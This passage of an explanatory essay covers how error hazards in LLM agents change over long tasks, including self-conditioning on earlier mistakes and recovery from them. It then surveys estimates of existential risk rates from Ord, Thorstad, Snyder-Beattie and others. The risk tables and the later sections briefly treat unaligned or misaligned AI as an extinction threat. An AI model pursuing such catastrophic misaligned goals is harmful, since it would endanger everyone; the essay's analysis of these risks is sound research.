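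They tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, even though the team counted a turn as correct whenever the model added the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was correct.

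To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors. Even when the history was entirely correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. They call this effect, in which mistakes in a model's earlier answers make new ones more likely, self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but still became less accurate when the history contained errors.

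If one error is enough to fail a task, every surviving run is free of errors, so self-conditioning cannot raise the hazard. Only the effect of length can, and for the largest models it was small over 100 turns. On METR's tasks, however, an agent can make a mistake, fix it and still pass. Self-conditioning could make the hazard rise on those tasks, because a growing share of the surviving runs would contain a mistake.

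Reasoning models did not show self-conditioning. With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of their earlier answers was wrong, even when all were. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Asking the Gemma3 models to think step by step did not have the same benefit. In a test of how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. At a constant hazard, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps, but a single point on the curve cannot show whether the hazard is constant.

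It is less clear how far this carries over to realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require research and tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). They acknowledge that judging which steps were correct is subjective. The analysis also covers only failures, so it leaves out runs in which an agent made similar mistakes and recovered.

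Different parts of the same task can have different hazards. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records in a row without reasoning, numbering each one and flagging any code it had seen before. The model never miscounted in 8,000 steps, but its hazard for recognising repeated codes rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half to 0.011 in the second.

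The recognition task had become harder by then. Codes repeated after 150 or 300 steps could appear only late in the run, and the model had more old codes to confuse with new ones. On codes repeated after 5 or 40 steps, the model did no worse in the second half than in the first. So even within one task, a rising hazard may reflect harder steps rather than a deteriorating agent.

Serval also tested recovery by adding 10 to the model's count partway through. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. When a reminder of the correct count came before each later record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps every time.

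Studies of more realistic agents also find that errors tend to follow errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) reports that GPT-4's code edits in one system eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Task difficulty alone could produce this pattern, since a hard task makes both the first failure and the next more likely. But in another comparison, with the model and task held fixed, an unusual tool call still raised the chance of another by 22.7 percentage points.

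Wang and colleagues also used an AI model to trace the causes of 95 failed runs, and the median fault occurred 18% of the way through. The hazard might start high and fall, but the faults may also look early because the study recorded the earliest one that contributed to each failure, and an agent may keep running for a long time after it goes wrong.

A simple model illustrates the importance of recovery. At each step, a run with no errors has a 3% chance of developing one, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If agents never recover, the hazard starts at zero and climbs towards 3% per step as errors accumulate, and about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a run with an error has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, the hazard levels off near 0.5% per step and about 60% of runs survive 100 steps.

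## Estimating the rate of existential catastrophe

An AI agent can attempt the same task many times, but humanity has only one history, which in survival analysis is a single censored observation. The species is at least as old as its oldest known fossils and has not gone extinct. A rate of zero fits this record best, so the record cannot give a useful estimate of the rate and can only show which rates are implausibly high.

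### What humanity's survival rules out

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) assumed that natural causes of extinction, including asteroids, supervolcanoes and unknown hazards, have a constant combined rate μ. The chance of surviving t years is then e^(−μt). Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be e^(−14.3), or less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would be e^(−2.3), or about 10%. They therefore consider the first rate almost impossible and the second unlikely. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers both limits tenfold.

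The 10% is the chance of such a long record if the rate is 1 in 87,000. The chance that the rate is that high is a different quantity, because it also depends on how plausible that rate was before anyone looked at the record.

But only survivors can study the record. If it takes a species 200,000 years to develop science, anyone who dates its fossils will find at least 200,000 years of survival, no matter how dangerous the world has been. To measure this bias, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the time a species needs before it can study its own past. In their simplest version, a species gains this ability by chance, at a constant rate. Even if that rate is extremely low, the limits loosen only to about 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 51,000.

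The bias is small, and a long record of survival is still evidence of a low extinction rate, because a species that faces a high rate must develop science early or not at all. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and science typically takes a million years to develop. The few species that develop science will have taken about 1,000 years on average, so they will see a short record.

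The bias becomes severe only if science takes a nearly fixed time to develop. If it always took 200,000 years, every species that developed it would have survived at least that long, so its survival record would provide no evidence about the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a nearly fixed time implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years would have been about 1 in 500 million (the paper gives 1 in 200 million). Anyone who accepts that something so unlikely happened should also allow a small chance that science could have developed much sooner. The timing was not rigid, since art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe.

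Evidence that depends less on human survival supports the same conclusion. The typical human-like species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Even the highest estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence.

The limit applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over those 200,000 years. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years. Even if they carried a yearly extinction risk as high as 1 in 35, humanity would have had a 10% chance of surviving those 80 years. Modern conditions can also worsen an old danger, as air travel does for disease. The limit also covers only extinction, whereas an existential catastrophe could be a collapse from which survivors never recover.

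### The estimates in *The Precipice*

For new dangers, researchers have to rely largely on judgement. The best-known figures are Ord's personal estimates for the next hundred years in *The Precipice* (2020). The table converts some of them to yearly rates, assuming each risk is spread evenly over the century.

| Cause | Chance in the next 100 years | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 1 in 6 | 0.18% |
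| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 0.11% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| All natural risks | about 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |

Nobody measured these yearly rates, and Ord did not claim that the risks are spread evenly. If the whole AI risk fell within a single decade, the hazard would be about 1% a year during that decade and zero for the rest of the century.

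In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord judged that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed. He gave no new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones heavily and none had changed much. Among the encouraging changes, he noted that language models are not inherently agents, but this is less reassuring now that companies routinely run them as agents.

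Ord wrote that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, MichaelA (2020) argued that this range is too narrow and that even the order of magnitude may be uncertain. He also found it unclear whether "unaligned AI" covers only systems that pursue their own goals or also systems that obey a malicious owner.

Forecasters disagree by far more than a factor of three. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 at about 0.01%, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is over 300 times higher, and his longer period and broader definition of catastrophe probably explain only part of the gap.

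Extrapolating from smaller disasters is not much more reliable. titotal's blog post *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* extends the trend in deaths from terrorist attacks and gets a 3 in a billion chance of extinction within 50 years. But the data cover only three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers seven more, so a slight bend in the trend could change the answer a thousandfold.

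Comparing many uncertain estimates creates another bias, known as the optimizer's curse, in which the estimator has probably overestimated the risk they rank highest. A simulation in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high* (titotal, 2026) found a median overestimate of more than 50,000-fold for the top risk. The author, who disclaims expertise, calls the figure highly uncertain. It depends on the size of the errors in the original estimates, which nobody knows.

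*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments should not use such forecasts for AI. Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 published estimates in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* and took the milder view that no method is best overall, but some suit particular purposes better than others.

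### Constant and falling risk

Long-run risk depends on how the hazard changes after this century, so even a precise figure for this century would be little help in estimating it. The table shows three hazard paths that all start at 1 in 6.

| Risk in each century | Survival after 10 centuries | After 100 centuries | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 … | 16% | 1 in 83 million | 0 |
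| Falling slowly: 1/6, 1/12, 1/18 … | 60% | 41% | 0 |
| Halving: 1/6, 1/12, 1/24 … | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the cumulative hazard stays finite over all future time. Catastrophe is eventually certain if the hazard levels off at any positive rate, or if it falls too slowly, as in the second row.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use this condition to argue that faster technological progress can make humanity safer. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, and progress passes through each level once. Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each level and therefore the total hazard. If progress caused the risk to halve each century in the table, doubling its speed would raise the chance of surviving forever from 70% to 84%. Stopping progress would keep the hazard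 at its current level forever, making eventual catastrophe certain.

The argument requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. If safety measures arrive on a fixed schedule, faster progress elsewhere can turn a finite total hazard into an infinite one, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner show with an example. The argument also fails for dangers that come from developing a technology rather than from having it. If an experiment carries the same risk whenever it takes place, doing it sooner does not reduce that risk.

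The mixture effect can also make the estimated hazard fall even when the world is not getting safer. Suppose the true risk is constant, and an observer thinks it is equally likely to be 1 in 6 or 1 in 600 per century. The expected risk for the first century is 8.4%. If humanity survives ten centuries, the higher rate becomes much less likely, and the expected risk for the next century drops to 2.5%.

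That uncertainty also affects forecasts made today. The observer should put the chance of surviving ten centuries at 57%, which is the average of the survival chances at the two rates. Using the average rate of 8.4% in every century would give only 42%.

The estimated risk from climate change has fallen in both ways. Ord points out that efforts to limit emissions have reduced the actual danger by making the worst warming less likely. Scientists have also narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which lowered the estimated risk of extreme warming without any change in the climate's actual sensitivity.

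### How much is it worth to reduce this century's risk?

The path of the hazard also affects how much there is to gain by reducing risk now. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, examined this with a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives has value v, every century carries the same extinction risk r, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is

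v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, the future is worth four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it gains v for this century and v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which add up to v/r. The action is therefore worth

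fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out. When r is higher, there is more risk to remove, but the future that the action protects is shorter by the same factor. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%, so uncertainty about r makes no difference.

Under other assumptions, reducing the risk is worth less when the risk is high. Cutting it by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005v if the risk is 20% and 0.5v if it is 0.2%. If the value of each century grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times the first, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v at 20% and 50v at 0.2%. Thorstad concludes that people who think the risk is high have less reason than they suppose to think that reducing it is overwhelmingly important.

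### The time of perils

This conclusion does not follow if the high risk is temporary. The "time of perils" hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that humanity has acquired dangerous technology before learning to manage it, and that the risk will fall to a low level if humanity survives this period.

Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and a much lower rate q afterwards. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

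fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q.

The second term is the increased chance of reaching the safe period multiplied by the value of that period. In *High risk, low reward*, the later version of his paper, Thorstad calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk when r is 20%.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
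|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The value is large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect both. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they do not explain how this would cut the risk by several orders of magnitude. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but natural risks are a tiny part of the total risk Ord estimates. A misaligned AI or an engineered pathogen capable of killing everyone on Earth could probably also reach a colony on Mars.

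An early draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper makes an economic argument that Thorstad takes more seriously. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. The hazard could then rise at first and fall later. Thorstad objects that the draft treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the main worries are about technology, and that governments may not choose the best policy.

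In the 2024 version, new technology raises the hazard directly unless society gives up some consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the best policy can still lower the hazard fast enough for long-term survival, even if the planner cares little about the distant future. They consider the new model robust to Thorstad's criticism. It answers the point about consumption, but it assumes a competent planner and so doesn't predict what governments will do.

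Other replies question whether a risk that repeats every century is the right model. One commenter on the forum version of Thorstad's paper notes that even a risk of 0.01% per century leaves almost no chance of surviving ten billion years, and finds this conclusion absurd. The commenter adds that engineers routinely reduce failure rates by enormous factors. But engineers can test many copies of an aircraft and learn from the crashes, which is impossible with a civilisation.

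Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, treats the arrival of superintelligent AI as a danger that humanity faces only once. A benign AI might also remove other risks. If AI poses a one-time risk of 1 in 10 and the rest of Ord's 1 in 6 recurs every century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is 42%, compared with 16% if the whole risk recurs. But the chance of surviving forever is still zero unless the other risks also fall.

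The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that the hypothesis does not have to be probable, because even a 1% chance of an extremely valuable future can dominate an expected-value calculation. In the most favourable case in the table, a 1% chance of 160v contributes 1.6v, which is 16 times the action's value in the simple model. With a later risk of 1% per century, however, it contributes only 0.016v. The reply therefore works only if there is a reasonable chance of a very large drop in risk.

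Thorstad answers in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) that even a probability of 1% needs an argument. The most valuable scenarios require the risk to be high now, to fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and to stay low for perhaps a million years. He sees no obvious reason to give all three together a probability near 1%, or even near 10^(−15). In a comment on the post, Yetter-Chappell replies that the 1% was only an illustration, and that Thorstad's paper had called the case for the hypothesis "inconclusive", which falls well short of showing that its probability is negligible. Both positions are consistent with the same mathematics, but they differ on how likely a large and lasting drop in the hazard is, which cannot be determined from the record of survival or from forecasts for this century.

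### One set of forecasts, three hazard models

Sepulveda-Jimenez (2026) tested how much the assumed path of the hazard rate matters by estimating the chance of an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation within 1,000 years under three models. The first is a time of perils. In the second, civilisation moves at random between stages and could collapse from any of several competing causes. In the third, the hazard depends on how technological capabilities and governance develop.

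Sepulveda-Jimenez used Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' limit to set the natural extinction rate, and updated the models' other rates using the Persuasion Tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100. Across the models, the median chance of collapse over ten centuries ranged from about 1% to 49%, or 0.1% to 6.5% per century if the risk is spread evenly. The gap between models was larger than the uncertainty within any one of them, and Sepulveda-Jimenez attributes almost all of the variation to the choice of model.

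The gap may partly reflect different situations, since the 1% figure is for a "post-alignment" case, which appears to assume that humanity has already solved AI alignment. The forecasts also concern extinction, while the models predict collapse. When Sepulveda-Jimenez added a parameter for the relation between extinction and collapse, the forecasts provided almost no information about it. The forecasts stop at 2100, so the chosen model determines the hazard for more than nine of the ten centuries.
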